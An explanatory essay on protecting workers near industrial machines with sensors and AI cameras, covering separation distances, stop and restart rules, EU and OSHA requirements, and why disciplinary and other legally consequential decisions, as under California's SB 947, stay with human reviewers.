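Sites use the term "restricted zone" for both administrative boundaries and danger zones. An administrative boundary keeps people without permission out of an area, such as a storeroom full of expensive tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, defines a danger zone as any zone in or around a machine where a person's health or safety is at risk.

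If a stranger enters the storeroom, the site may lose some tools over the next few minutes, so a guard has time to look at the camera image and ask the person what they are doing. The guard's response depends on who the person is. Near the robot, identity is irrelevant because the arm would injure an authorised technician as badly as a stranger. Software that ignored everyone with a valid badge would leave the site's own technicians unprotected. The camera at the robot therefore doesn't need to recognise anyone, and the site can stop the arm without recording a name.

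### Detecting people near a machine

The usual protection is a fence with an interlocked gate. A switch on the gate stops the machine when someone opens the gate and prevents a restart until the gate is closed. Some machines, such as a saw whose blade coasts for 20 seconds, take longer to stop than a person takes to reach them. For these, the Machinery Regulation also requires a lock that keeps the gate closed until the danger has passed. The switch detects only whether the gate is open, so it does not respond to someone who climbs over the fence.

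A light curtain doesn't physically block the opening, and it no longer detects a person who has stepped all the way through its beams. A laser scanner sweeps a beam across an area near the floor and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. It keeps detecting a person who stands in that area, but it may miss someone who has climbed onto the machine's frame above the beam.

Cameras can also protect people without AI. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards, covers two kinds of camera device. One detects when something blocks its view of a known pattern, and the other measures depth by comparing images from different angles. Neither has to recognise a person, so a pallet in the zone also stops the machine. An AI camera has the advantage that it can keep the machine running when only a pallet is in the zone, but it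 might also misclassify a person as a pallet and fail to stop the machine.

A camera that only sounds a buzzer is an advisory device. It can freeze on an image of an empty floor without anyone noticing. The Machinery Regulation is stricter about protective devices, requiring that moving parts stop or be unable to start if a component of the device fails or is missing. If a site relies on the camera to protect people, something has to detect the frozen image and stop the machine.

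The required dependability is also much higher. Level d, on the scale from a to e in ISO 13849-1, allows an average of less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about one in 114 years of continuous operation. If someone approached a machine twice a day, an AI camera that overlooks 5% of people would fail to stop it about once every ten days. The comparison is rough because the standard's figure covers control system failures and not misread images, but the gap is very large.

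### How far away the detector has to be

ISO 13855 gives a formula for the separation distance, the minimum distance between the point where a device responds and the hazard. Many engineers know it in its older form:

S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time from detection until the machine is safe, and C is an extra distance for how far someone can reach past the device before it responds. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula in the 2024 edition:

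S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

DDS is the new name for C, according to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation. Z is an additional allowance for factors such as measurement errors and brakes that weaken with use. K is 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for a reaching arm. T includes the response time of the safety devices, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance. An engineer who measures T uses the highest of ten measurements, so the distance depends on the slowest stop.

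Suppose a robot's safety devices respond in 0.15 seconds, the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, and the tolerance is 0.05 seconds. T is then 0.5 seconds, and a person walks 0.8 metres in that time.

| Arrangement | Response time | Distance before the extra allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | 0.5 seconds | 0.8 metres |
| Automatic stop after the camera watches for another half second | 1 second | 1.6 metres |
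| Stop after an operator approves it within five seconds | 5.5 seconds | 8.8 metres |
| Stop after a three-minute check, as at the solvent pump | 180.5 seconds | 289 metres |

Few factories have nine free metres around every machine. Even in those that do, most people who come within nine metres are only walking past, so the operator would have to answer a stream of alerts, each within five seconds. Requiring a human to approve each stop is therefore unworkable. Giving the operator five seconds to veto the stop has the same problem, because the machine keeps moving while the operator decides.

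The extra half second in the table comes from requiring a detection in several consecutive images. That delay hardly matters for a smoke camera, but here it doubles the distance.

Even the automatic stop has limits. ISO does not cover running, jumping or falling, and someone running at 4 metres per second covers 2 metres in half a second. If the machine moves towards the person, the distance also has to include the machine's travel. For example, a transport robot driving at 1 metre per second might take half a second to respond and another second to brake. It travels 1 metre before it stops, while a person walking towards it covers 2.4 metres, so the detector has to reach at least 3.4 metres ahead. Waiting five seconds for approval before stopping would raise that to 16.4 metres.

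### Warning, slowing and stopping

A site can divide the space around a machine into zones that each trigger a different response. NVIDIA's *Using the Power of AI to Make Factories Safer* describes a system that the company built with two other firms. A camera detects a worker approaching a mobile machine. If the worker enters the outer zone, a visible alarm comes on. If the worker continues into the inner zone, the system triggers the machine's emergency stop over Wi-Fi.

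This order makes sense because the least disruptive response comes first and may make the others unnecessary. Slowing the machine, the step in between, can let people walk past more closely without stopping production. If the robot needs only 0.3 seconds to reach a safe state at reduced speed, the stop distance shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.5 metres.

The Wi-Fi command needs more care. The Machinery Regulation requires that a lost wireless connection create no hazard, so the machine should stop whenever it loses the signal. Emergency stop devices must also back up other safeguards, not replace them. The example therefore works best on a machine that already has its own scanner.

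| Action | If the action is wrong | How hard it is to undo | Suitable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Someone looks up for nothing | It ends by itself | Act alone |
| Slow the machine | Slightly lower output | Seconds | Act alone |
| Stop the machine | Lost production, and sometimes a new danger | Minutes, unless the stop itself does damage | Act alone, with a type of stop that suits the process |
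| Lock a gate against entry | Someone waits outside | Seconds | Act alone, if people inside can always leave |
| Unlock a gate for entry | Someone reaches a moving part | Impossible after a serious injury | Act alone only when a reliable sensor confirms standstill |
| Restart the machine | It crushes someone inside | Impossible | Human approval, which sensors can block but not replace |

### When stopping is dangerous

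Most stops are easy to undo, but whether they are safe depends on what the machine was holding or cooling. If a crane carries a steel plate on an electromagnet, cutting all power stops the crane and drops the plate. Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop has to work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and a machine must not drop what it holds, even in a power failure. The crane therefore needs a brake that holds without power, and the magnet needs a separate power supply.

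A chemical reaction can continue after the machinery stops. Suppose a worker steps into the marked area around a reactor, and the camera stops everything there, including the stirrer. Without stirring, the cooling water in the reactor's wall can't draw enough heat from the middle of the batch. If the batch warms by 2 °C a minute and becomes uncontrollable after a rise of 30 °C, the site has at most 15 minutes to restart the stirrer, and probably less, because most reactions speed up as they heat up. The camera should stop only the part that could injure the worker. If that part is the stirrer's drive shaft, a fixed cover over the shaft is better than stopping it.

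The kind of stop also affects how much damage a false alarm does. *AI-Driven Safety Systems* (Di Paco, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds for a small production cell in which a robot loads a lathe. A Category 0 stop removes the power. This is safer, but the process may be unable to resume where it left off, which could ruin a part after hours of work. A Category 2 stop halts the robot but leaves the power on, so the lathe can finish its cut. Because the powered arm could still move, the Machinery Regulation requires the control system to monitor and maintain the standstill. A site could use a Category 2 stop for a weak alert and cut the power if the arm moves or the person comes closer.

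### Doors that lock and unlock

Locking a gate against entry makes someone wait briefly, but the same lock can kill a person if it keeps them inside during a fire. The employee who died in the carbon dioxide vault was also behind a locked door. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to have a way to prevent people from becoming enclosed or, if that is impossible, a way to call for help. Help may come too late in a fire, so a handle on the inside that opens the lock without power is safer, provided it also stops the machine.

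Designers have to decide what the lock does in a power failure. If it unlocks, people can escape, but someone outside can reach a blade that is still coasting. If it stays locked, it keeps people away from the blade but may trap someone inside. An inside handle removes most of this conflict because it lets people leave while the gate stays locked from the outside.

A fire alarm can unlock a storeroom immediately, since the worst likely result of a false alarm is theft. At a robot cell, the alarm should stop the robot, then unlock the gate for entry once the arm is still. ISO lists unconditional unlocking of a guard, along with reset and restart, as an action that can immediately increase the risk.

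### Why a restart needs more evidence

The system can stop a machine when it detects a sign of one person in the danger zone. Before the machine restarts, someone has to be confident that nobody is there, including behind the machine and under the conveyor.

The press example shows that a camera can be accurate enough to let a machine keep running but far too inaccurate to justify restarting it. The press should stay stopped until the probability that someone is in danger falls below about 0.01%, the same threshold that justifies stopping it. During normal running, that probability is about 1 in 200,000 when the camera detects nobody. After a stop, somebody may well have gone in to clear a jam. If the chance of that is 20% and the same camera misses 5% of people, there is still about a 1.2% chance that someone is inside when it detects nobody, which is more than 100 times the threshold.

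The Machinery Regulation generally requires a deliberate human action to restart a machine, whatever caused the stop. Releasing an emergency stop button may permit a restart but must not cause one. The operator must be able to confirm from the control panel that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. Where neither is possible, a signal must warn people in time for them to leave or to prevent the start. ISO adds that if a person can get completely inside the protected space, the design needs extra measures to prevent a restart while they are there, such as placing the reset button where nobody inside can reach it.

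Requiring an operator to approve a machine's start is weak protection on its own, because she may not know that a colleague is kneeling behind it. Sensors should therefore be able to block the start command. Anyone working inside the restricted zone for longer periods should also lock off the power, which is a legal duty in many places.

The regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself if this creates no hazard. For example, a transport robot that stops for a pedestrian may drive on when its scanner shows a clear path. Requiring approval every time would be unreasonable. A robot cell is different because a person could be inside it unseen, which could not happen in the two metres of open floor ahead of a slow vehicle.

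### AI in a safety function

Di Paco and colleagues describe a production cell that has conventional safeguards and adds AI for hazards that manufacturers usually address only with warnings in the manual, such as operators tampering with guards. Workers wear radio tags, and cameras detect people and printed markers on the guards. Fixed rules determine the final decision. For example, if the lathe is running in automatic mode with its door open, the system reports tampering. Depending on the situation, it sounds an alarm or stops the machine.

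This design partly meets the demand that deterministic logic, not a learned model, should make safety-critical decisions. Engineers can test each rule, but the rules still depend on a learned model to find people in the camera images. The production system also stops if the AI module's ready signal disappears or its two output channels differ.

As with the two sensors at the gas valve, a simple rule for combining tags and cameras cannot reduce both false alarms and misses, although Di Paco and colleagues argue that the combination does, because both sensors would have to fail together. If either sensor can stop the lathe, the system misses fewer open doors but raises more false alarms, and if both have to agree, the reverse is true.

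The paper proposes a design but does not yet show that it is safe. The next steps are to build and test the prototype, and the paper describes determining the supervisory system's performance level as a challenge. NVIDIA's description of its platform doesn't provide the missing evidence. It mentions a safety-certified microcontroller that handles voltage and temperature monitors, but that certification doesn't cover how well an AI model finds people.

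Testing can provide some of the missing evidence, but it takes many trials. If a camera detects people in 30,000 independent trials without a miss, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1 in 10,000 under those conditions. A new work uniform or a model update could make much of that testing obsolete.

### The European rules for machines with AI

The Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that a correction moved the date from 14 January. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The same applies to such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine.

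Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a model that keeps learning in the factory, but it may not cover one that was trained on examples and then fixed before delivery, as most are. A manufacturer who reads the term narrowly might avoid the mandatory assessment for most AI cameras.

The regulation also requires that machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy stay within their defined task and movement space, and that it be possible to correct them at all times. Software that performs a safety function must enable its safety decisions to be recorded. The record is kept for one year solely to demonstrate conformity to an authority, a purpose that does not include disciplining the person who entered the zone.

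EU law requires the European Commission to consider how severe the possible harm is, including whether it can be reversed, when deciding which kinds of machine need stricter assessment. As in the severity classes of ISO 13849-1, reversibility here refers to the injury, not the machine's action.

Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, most of the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone the Machinery Regulation itself, as the certification company Intertek stresses in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*. Manufacturers may therefore have to comply with that regulation for up to a year and a half before the detailed AI requirements apply.

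The Omnibus also narrows what the AI Act counts as a safety function. The system's intended purpose, as its provider defines it, must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A supplier could therefore describe a camera as an efficiency tool, and a factory might still connect it to the stop circuit. However, a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people, whatever the supplier calls it. A site that wants to rely on such a camera to stop machines should ask the supplier for evidence that it is suitable.

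### The robot at the pepper plant

On 7 November 2023, a robot killed a technician at a pepper-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs robots and had come to check the machine. The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* puts the accident at about 7:45 pm, during a test of the robot's sensor. The robot's arms grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, according to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death*, and he died of head and chest injuries.

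The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish a worker from the boxes it was handling. Kang Jin-gi, who led investigations at the local police station, told reporters that the robot had no advanced AI and simply moved boxes onto pallets, so it may never have been able to distinguish people from boxes. Its sensor perhaps detected only that something was in the place where a box should be.

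The police investigated whether the machine was unsafe or defective, according to NBC Chicago. Which safeguard failed depends on details such as whether the cell had an interlocked gate, whether someone had bypassed it and whether the test required power. Whichever safeguard failed, an access list would not have protected the technician, because he had permission to be there. He was also within the robot's reach, so a stop that needed someone's approval would have come too late.

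Testing a sensor is a particular problem because the test itself may trigger the machine. The European regulation, which did not apply to this robot, addresses this situation. If a machine has to run with a safeguard disabled, its control mode must prevent anyone from setting off a dangerous movement by acting on the machine's sensors, and must let the machine move only while the operator holds a control. The technician might have been safe if he could have tested the sensor with the arm disconnected and read the signal on a screen. An AI camera might have stopped the arm, but only if it had stayed active during the test.

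Maintenance also played a part in other accidents. The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023) mentions that a robot seriously injured a worker in Gunsan that March while he was examining it, and the worker on the food plant's packaging line was hurt during scheduled maintenance. These few cases can't show how common such accidents are, but they are a reason to test a zone system during repairs as well as in normal production.

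Presence detection could protect workers who bypass a gate. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* describes a 1981 case in which the Japanese maintenance worker Kenji Urada climbed over a robot's safety fence instead of opening it, which would have cut the power. He accidentally activated the robot, which crushed him. His colleagues did not know that opening the fence would stop it. A detector inside the fence could have stopped the robot without their help.

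## Why legally consequential actions are kept with people

Legally consequential actions change someone's rights, duties or liability. Stopping the robot that killed Kenji Urada would not have changed anyone's rights. After a stop like that, though, a site may still have to make legally consequential decisions, such as whether to report an accident, whether the robot is safe to use again, and whether to discipline the person who climbed the fence.

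| Action | What it changes | If it is wrong | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal or another sanction | A worker's job, pay or record | Someone loses income for a breach he did not commit or could not avoid | Days |
| Signing a permit to enter a tank | Workers may go in | They may suffocate | The tank can usually wait |
| Certifying equipment as safe | Staff may rely on it | Someone trusts a broken guard | Usually days |
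| Reporting an accident | A regulator may investigate | The official record is wrong or missing | Hours or days |
| Authorising a return to work | An injured worker resumes his duties | He gets hurt again, or loses pay although he has recovered | Days |

None of these decisions has to be made within seconds, so waiting for a person's approval does almost no harm. Approval is therefore worthwhile even if the person catches only a modest share of the errors.

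Legally consequential actions change what people are allowed to do. When a supervisor signs a permit to enter a tank, for example, the air inside stays the same, but workers may then go in. These actions are easily confused with those that the law requires to be automatic, such as some of the fire alarms, carbon dioxide releases and reactor pump stops described earlier, which work through their physical effects.

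Some actions are both physical barriers and sanctions. A gate that stays shut when a worker has no helmet is a barrier, but keeping him out is also a sanction if the firm docks his pay for starting late. The firm can separate the two by letting the gate operate without human approval and paying him for the wait.

### Permits and padlocks

A confined space, such as a tank or a silo, is one that a person can enter and work in but that has limited ways in or out and is unsuitable for continuous occupation. OSHA's rule for general industry requires a permit system if employees enter a confined space that may contain a serious hazard, such as toxic gas. Before anyone goes in, someone tests the air for oxygen, flammable gases and toxic gases, in that order. An entry supervisor named on the permit checks and signs it. OSHA's *Permitting process* contains the same signature requirement for building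 sites.

Software could do much of this work. The air counts as hazardous if it contains less than 19.5% or more than 23.5% oxygen, or if flammable gas exceeds 10% of the lowest concentration that can burn. A program could compare the readings with these limits. The rule also explicitly allows a tracking system to list who is inside, but a person still has to authorise the entry.

Entrants must leave the tank as quickly as possible when an evacuation alarm goes off, so a gas detector can trigger an evacuation without anyone's approval. If conditions no longer meet the permit's requirements, the supervisor must end the entry and cancel the permit. The permit stays cancelled even if the gas reading later falls.

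The supervisor's signature guarantees less than it seems to, because she verifies the tests by checking that the permit contains the right entries and could sign it without going near the tank. Two other requirements partly make up for this. The testers add their names or initials to the results, with the time of each test, and the entrants, who have the strongest reason to notice a missing reading, can see the completed permit before they go in.

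A padlock serves a similar purpose during maintenance. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019) covers repairs in which a machine could start unexpectedly or release stored energy, with exceptions for construction and some other industries. The workers doing the repair lock the switch or valve that cuts off the energy, and they must verify that the machine is de-energized before starting. Push buttons and other control-circuit devices do not count as isolation, so a stop command from a camera does not count either.

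When a group works on a machine, each worker attaches a personal lock and removes it when he stops working on the machine. If five people repair a conveyor, it can't start until all five have removed their locks. If one goes home and leaves his lock on, the employer may remove it only under a documented procedure. The employer must verify that he is not at the site, make all reasonable efforts to contact him, and ensure that he knows about the removal before he resumes work there.

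A camera or a badge reader could help confirm that the worker has left. But if the system misses someone behind the conveyor, cutting off the lock removes the only protection that does not depend on the system.

OSHA also requires an inspection of the lockout procedure at least once a year, by an authorised employee who does not use that procedure. The employer then certifies the inspection in a document that names the machine, the date, the employees involved and the inspector. Software could remind the inspector and fill in most of the form, but if it also filled in the findings, the certificate would be only as reliable as the software's assessment of the machine.

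### The duty argument

One argument for leaving such decisions to people is that employers have a legal duty to protect workers, and software can't hold a duty because no court can fine or imprison it. A person therefore has to make the decisions by which the employer fulfils that duty.

US and South Korean law both support these premises. A National Law Review article on AI in manufacturing notes that an employer cannot hand its duties under US safety law to a vendor or an algorithm, and remains liable for a violation even if it installed AI to prevent one. South Korean law also holds individual managers liable. According to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English translation of the *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2022), business owners and responsible managing officers must set up a safety management system with the necessary staff and budget, and must act to stop accidents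 from recurring. If they breach these duties and a worker dies, a court can impose at least a year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won, or both. The company can be fined up to 5 billion won, and may owe damages of up to five times the harm if the breach was intentional or grossly negligent.

The duty extends to a contractor's workers if the business actually controls the place or equipment. This provision addresses cases like the 2023 death at the pepper plant, where the technician worked for an outside installer. Whether the Act covered that plant would have depended partly on its size, because most businesses with fewer than 50 employees were exempt until January 2024.

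But the conclusion doesn't follow, because an employer also answers for an automatic trip. If a pressure switch fails to close the feed to a reactor, the employer cannot excuse itself by saying that the switch made the decision, and nobody concludes that a person should have closed the feed by hand. The argument depends on the further premise that an employer can fulfil a duty only by having a person decide each time, which is false.

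The Korean duties concern budgets, staff, management systems and the prevention of repeat accidents. The articles on industrial accidents do not specify who or what must stop a machine. A manager who installs a reliable automatic stop may fulfill the duties better than one who assigns a tired operator to watch a screen. In Germany, safety law may even oblige an employer to use robots if they are safer than traditional methods, according to Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer in *Smart but Safe*.

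Defenders of the argument can reply that the law assigns some duties to particular people. The confined-space rule requires the named supervisor's signature, and the lockout rule requires the worker's own lock. A program that signed for the supervisor would breach the confined-space rule even if every reading were correct. The argument succeeds in these cases, but only because the law specifies who must act. It can't establish that the law should do so, or that a person should approve actions the law doesn't address.

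Liability gives managers a reason to supervise. Under the Korean Act, a company avoids the additional fine if it was not negligent in its attention and supervision. This is a good reason to have someone set the limits of an automatic system, test it and read its fault reports, but a much weaker reason to have someone approve each stop.

### Reasons that a camera cannot see

The fairness argument applies mainly to sanctions:

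1. A worker deserves a sanction only if he broke a rule without a good enough reason.
2. The reason is often missing from the data that the software receives.
3. The worker usually knows the reason, so someone should hear him before deciding.
4. Hearing him properly means judging whether his reason is good enough, which is a job for a person.

The worker who pulled off his fogged goggles is one example. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives another, in which software reviews time cards and identifies an employee as chronically absent. The software counts the absences correctly but lacks the information that the employee is on protected leave, which a person finds by reading the file.

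If an employer dismissed anyone without a harness, whatever the reason, the camera would record everything needed to apply the rule. But the firm would also dismiss people who gave their harness to a colleague in danger or followed a foreman's order, and workers would learn to obey the rule even when their own judgment was better.

Appeals could correct some of the software's mistakes, which is a more serious objection, but a hearing before dismissal can prevent more of them. In an invented example, software dismisses 100 workers, 30 of them wrongly. If half of those 30 appeal and 80% of their appeals succeed, 12 get their jobs back and 18 do not. If a manager hears all 100 first and recognises 80% of the wrongful cases, only 6 lose their jobs wrongly, and the same appeal process would reinstate 2 or 3 of those. The hearing does better here mainly because everyone gets one. An appeal helps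 only those who know about it, can afford the wait and think they have a chance, and a temporary worker with two weeks left on his contract has little reason to try.

For small, temporary measures, an appeal may well be enough. If the software signs a worker up for a half-hour refresher course, on paid time and with no note in their file, a quick way to object protects them adequately, and hearing each worker beforehand might take longer than the course.

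People may also not be fairer than software. A foreman may overlook his friend's missing helmet and report someone he dislikes for the same thing, whereas software applies the same threshold to both. This is an advantage if the cameras cover both workers equally well, and it is a reason to use the software to check the foreman, for example by comparing his reports with anonymous counts for the whole crew. But applying the same threshold doesn't explain why either worker had no helmet on, and software that lacks such facts will repeat the same mistakes.

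AI may weaken the last premise. A language model could collect the worker's account and compare it with the equipment log, and its questions might be better than a hurried manager's. The manager can also inspect the roof, ask the foreman in person, and admit that the firm caused the problem, although the software could at least prompt her to do so. The fairness argument therefore strongly supports hearing the worker before a serious sanction, but its support for the claim that only a person could ever do it well is less certain.

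### Someone who can explain the decision

A worker who is dismissed can reasonably expect the firm to explain why. A log can record which image triggered the alert, the alert threshold and the model version, but it can't provide a reason for choosing dismissal over a warning unless somebody considered that question. According to the accountability argument, a person has to make the decision so that someone can give the reasons and take responsibility for them.

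A person may sign off on an action without having considered it. Suppose a site's software sends a supervisor 60 proposed warnings and he has an hour to approve them, which leaves one minute for each. If one warning later proves unjustified, the firm can point to his signature, although he could hardly have discovered the mistake in that time.

Chiodo and colleagues use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the nominal approver, who absorbs the blame and protects the system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. They warn that a faulty system may stay in use as a result. At the site, an investigation that ends with "the supervisor approved it" might leave the camera's threshold unchanged.

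Sterz and colleagues give four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgment, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. A supervisor reviewing 60 warnings has the power to reject them, but he may not know how often the detector is wrong. If his manager expects him to clear the list by five o'clock, he also has a reason not to check the detector's accuracy.

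Chiodo and colleagues describe an unavoidable trade-off between explanation and responsibility. When a person is more involved, exchanging questions and answers with the machine throughout a decision, outsiders can follow more of the reasoning, but it is harder to attribute the result to either of them. When a person only approves the decision at the end, outsiders can see who signed but learn little about how the machine reached its proposal.

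The confined-space permit handles part of this trade-off fairly well, at least when people share the work. Several testers initial their own readings, so it is clear who can explain each one, and one supervisor authorises the entry, so it is clear who is responsible for it. A disciplinary file could work the same way, with the safety officer signing for the footage, the foreman for what he told the worker that day, and one manager for the sanction.

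If managers approve sanctions without properly considering them, the firm should improve the check, though the experiments on over-reliance described earlier suggest how hard that can be. Poor checks do not make automatic sanctions acceptable. Removing the manager's signature would mean the manager no longer served as a scapegoat, but the worker would still have no explanation. If a manager can properly consider only ten cases a week, the firm should pursue the ten most serious and use reminders for the rest.

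### California's rule on dismissals

A new Californian law applies some of this reasoning to discipline. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the bill, had said it could be the first such law in the United States. Other places, including Colorado, Illinois and New York City, already restrict automated tools in some employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026).

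Under *SB 947* (2026), published in full by the legislation tracker GovBuddy, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output for the decision.

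The employer must also give the employee a separate written notice when it announces a decision that relied primarily on the system. In the notice, the employer must state that it relied on the system, that a person reviewed the decision, whom the employee can contact, and that retaliation is illegal. Employees can ask for a meaningful description of their data that the system used.

The definition of an automated decision system covers software whose scores, classifications or recommendations assist or replace a person's judgment and materially affect people. A camera that classifies a worker as "no harness" would probably qualify once a manager uses the result to discipline the worker. The same camera might fall outside the definition if it only plays a reminder.

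The law has three weaknesses that matter for safety cameras. It lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it, so looking at the same picture again could be enough. It lists witness interviews only as an example of supporting information, so it does not itself guarantee that anyone hears the worker before the decision. It also leaves "primarily" undefined, and National Law Review expects employers and employees to fight over the word's meaning in court.

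The law deals with that uncertainty partly through the burden of proof. Once it is clear that an employer used such a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it met the review requirements. A cautious firm will therefore document a review whenever a camera started the disciplinary case.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If the authorities catch one skipped review in ten, the expected penalty for skipping a review is $50, which alone would not justify a proper review that costs the firm $180 in staff time. The statute also provides for punitive damages and lawyers' fees in civil actions, and the state's Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief during an investigation. These measures probably deter firms more than the $500 penalty. Unionised sites may be exempt, but only if their collective agreement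 explicitly waives the law, covers pay and working conditions, and provides protection from algorithmic management.

An earlier, much broader version of the law covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and job assignments, and usually required notice before an employer used the software (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He thought it imposed unfocused notice requirements on even harmless tools, although he agreed that unregulated use could harm workers (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). The final law is closer to a classification by action, since the same software can bring different duties depending on whether the employer uses it to discipline someone.

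From January 2027, a second law, AB 1883, bans workplace surveillance tools that use AI to infer a person's emotional state. It exempts tools used to ensure safety, but the scope of that exemption is still unclear. A firm might call a tool that detects anger in forklift drivers a safety measure, and that label would have too much influence on whether the tool is allowed.

European law also requires human involvement in some automated decisions. Chiodo and colleagues argue that Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and Article 14 of its AI Act treat this involvement too simply, because neither takes account of how much the person can contribute to the decision. A firm might ask its reviewer pointless questions and call that human oversight. The Californian rule is a little more specific. It requires the reviewer to corroborate the output and bars the firm from using it if the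 reviewer fails to do so, but it still lets the firm choose how thoroughly the reviewer checks.

### Legal requirements and company caution

Companies often present their own caution as a legal requirement. The National Law Review article on manufacturing advises employers to have people, not AI, make the final decision to stop or restart work, but it also notes that OSHA has no regulations specific to AI in safety programmes. The advice is reasonable for deciding whether to send a crew home after a weak alert, but waiting for a person to decide would be dangerous when a robot can reach someone in half a second.

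| Practice | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A named supervisor signs a confined-space permit | OSHA rules for general industry and for construction |
| A worker removes his own maintenance lock | OSHA rule, with a narrow exception |
| A person corroborates a dismissal based primarily on software | California, from 1 July 2027 |
| A manager hears the worker before a serious sanction | Good practice under the Californian statute, though a contract or another law may require it |
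| A person approves every emergency stop | Company caution, and often unsafe |
| A person starts the machine again after a stop | The EU's Machinery Regulation, with exceptions; elsewhere often company policy |

Restricting what AI may decide is also different from requiring a person to decide. Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer report that, under requirements the German accident insurers set out in 2021, AI systems that keep learning must not be able to make safety-critical decisions. An employer could comply by letting an operator intervene. It could also keep the learning system within fixed limits, pass its outputs through a separate validation layer, or have it switch to a safe state when the outputs are uncertain. A conventional circuit that stops the machine would also comply, without a person making the decision.

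The argument for leaving the decision to a person is least clear for accident reports, because a manager may avoid reporting an injury that could lead to an inspection. Software that sent a report after every detected fall would remove this temptation, but it would also report kneeling fitters as falls and name the wrong workers. A sensible compromise is for the software to draft and timestamp each report, and for a named manager to send it or record why none is due. The manager still decides but can't quietly forget the report, and an auditor can compare the drafts with the reports the firm sent.

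### A missing harness

Suppose a camera on a Californian building site detects a roofer without a harness near an edge in October 2027. A loudspeaker warns him to step back, and the software messages his supervisor, who brings him down. The danger is over within minutes, and if the alert was false, he can climb back up. The software then recommends dismissing him because this is his third alert of the year.

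The three alerts are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose 1 in 50 checks on the roof involves a missing harness, and the detector catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of workers who are wearing one. In 10,000 checks, it would produce 180 correct alerts and 196 false ones, so about 48% of its alerts would be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three alerts are right is about 11%. But the errors may well not be independent, because a harness under a rain jacket could trigger the same false alarm all winter.

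A safety officer checks the latest image and confirms that the harness is missing. The firm now knows that a breach took place, but not whether it justifies a dismissal. Suppose that in 40% of confirmed cases the worker has no good excuse. If a wrongful dismissal does four times as much harm as keeping someone who deserved to go, the firm needs to be at least 80% sure that the worker has no good excuse before dismissing them, and with only the confirmed image it can be just 40% sure.

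The manager asks the roofer what happened. He says the foreman took his harness at noon because the stitching had frayed, had no spare to give him, and told him to finish the job. The equipment log shows that someone returned the harness at 12:05, and the foreman confirms the rest. The roofer should keep his job. The site needs spare harnesses, and the manager needs to ask the foreman why he told the roofer to work without one.

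Under the California law, the alert was accurate but incomplete or misleading, so the firm cannot use it to dismiss the roofer. A reviewer who had only looked at the image again might have corroborated the alert, and the firm could then have argued that it had met the review requirement. The interview and the log protected him, but the statute permits them without requiring them. If he had complained about worn harnesses the week before, the firm would also have to consider whether it was punishing him for exercising a legal right.

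The case for a sanction would be strong if the log showed an intact harness in the worker's locker and two colleagues had heard him refuse to wear it. The manager would still have to judge whether his earlier alerts were genuine and check what the firm had done in similar cases. If she then dismissed him based on the camera's evidence, the notice would have to name someone he could contact about the decision. The manager would be the obvious choice because she heard his account and could explain why she rejected it.
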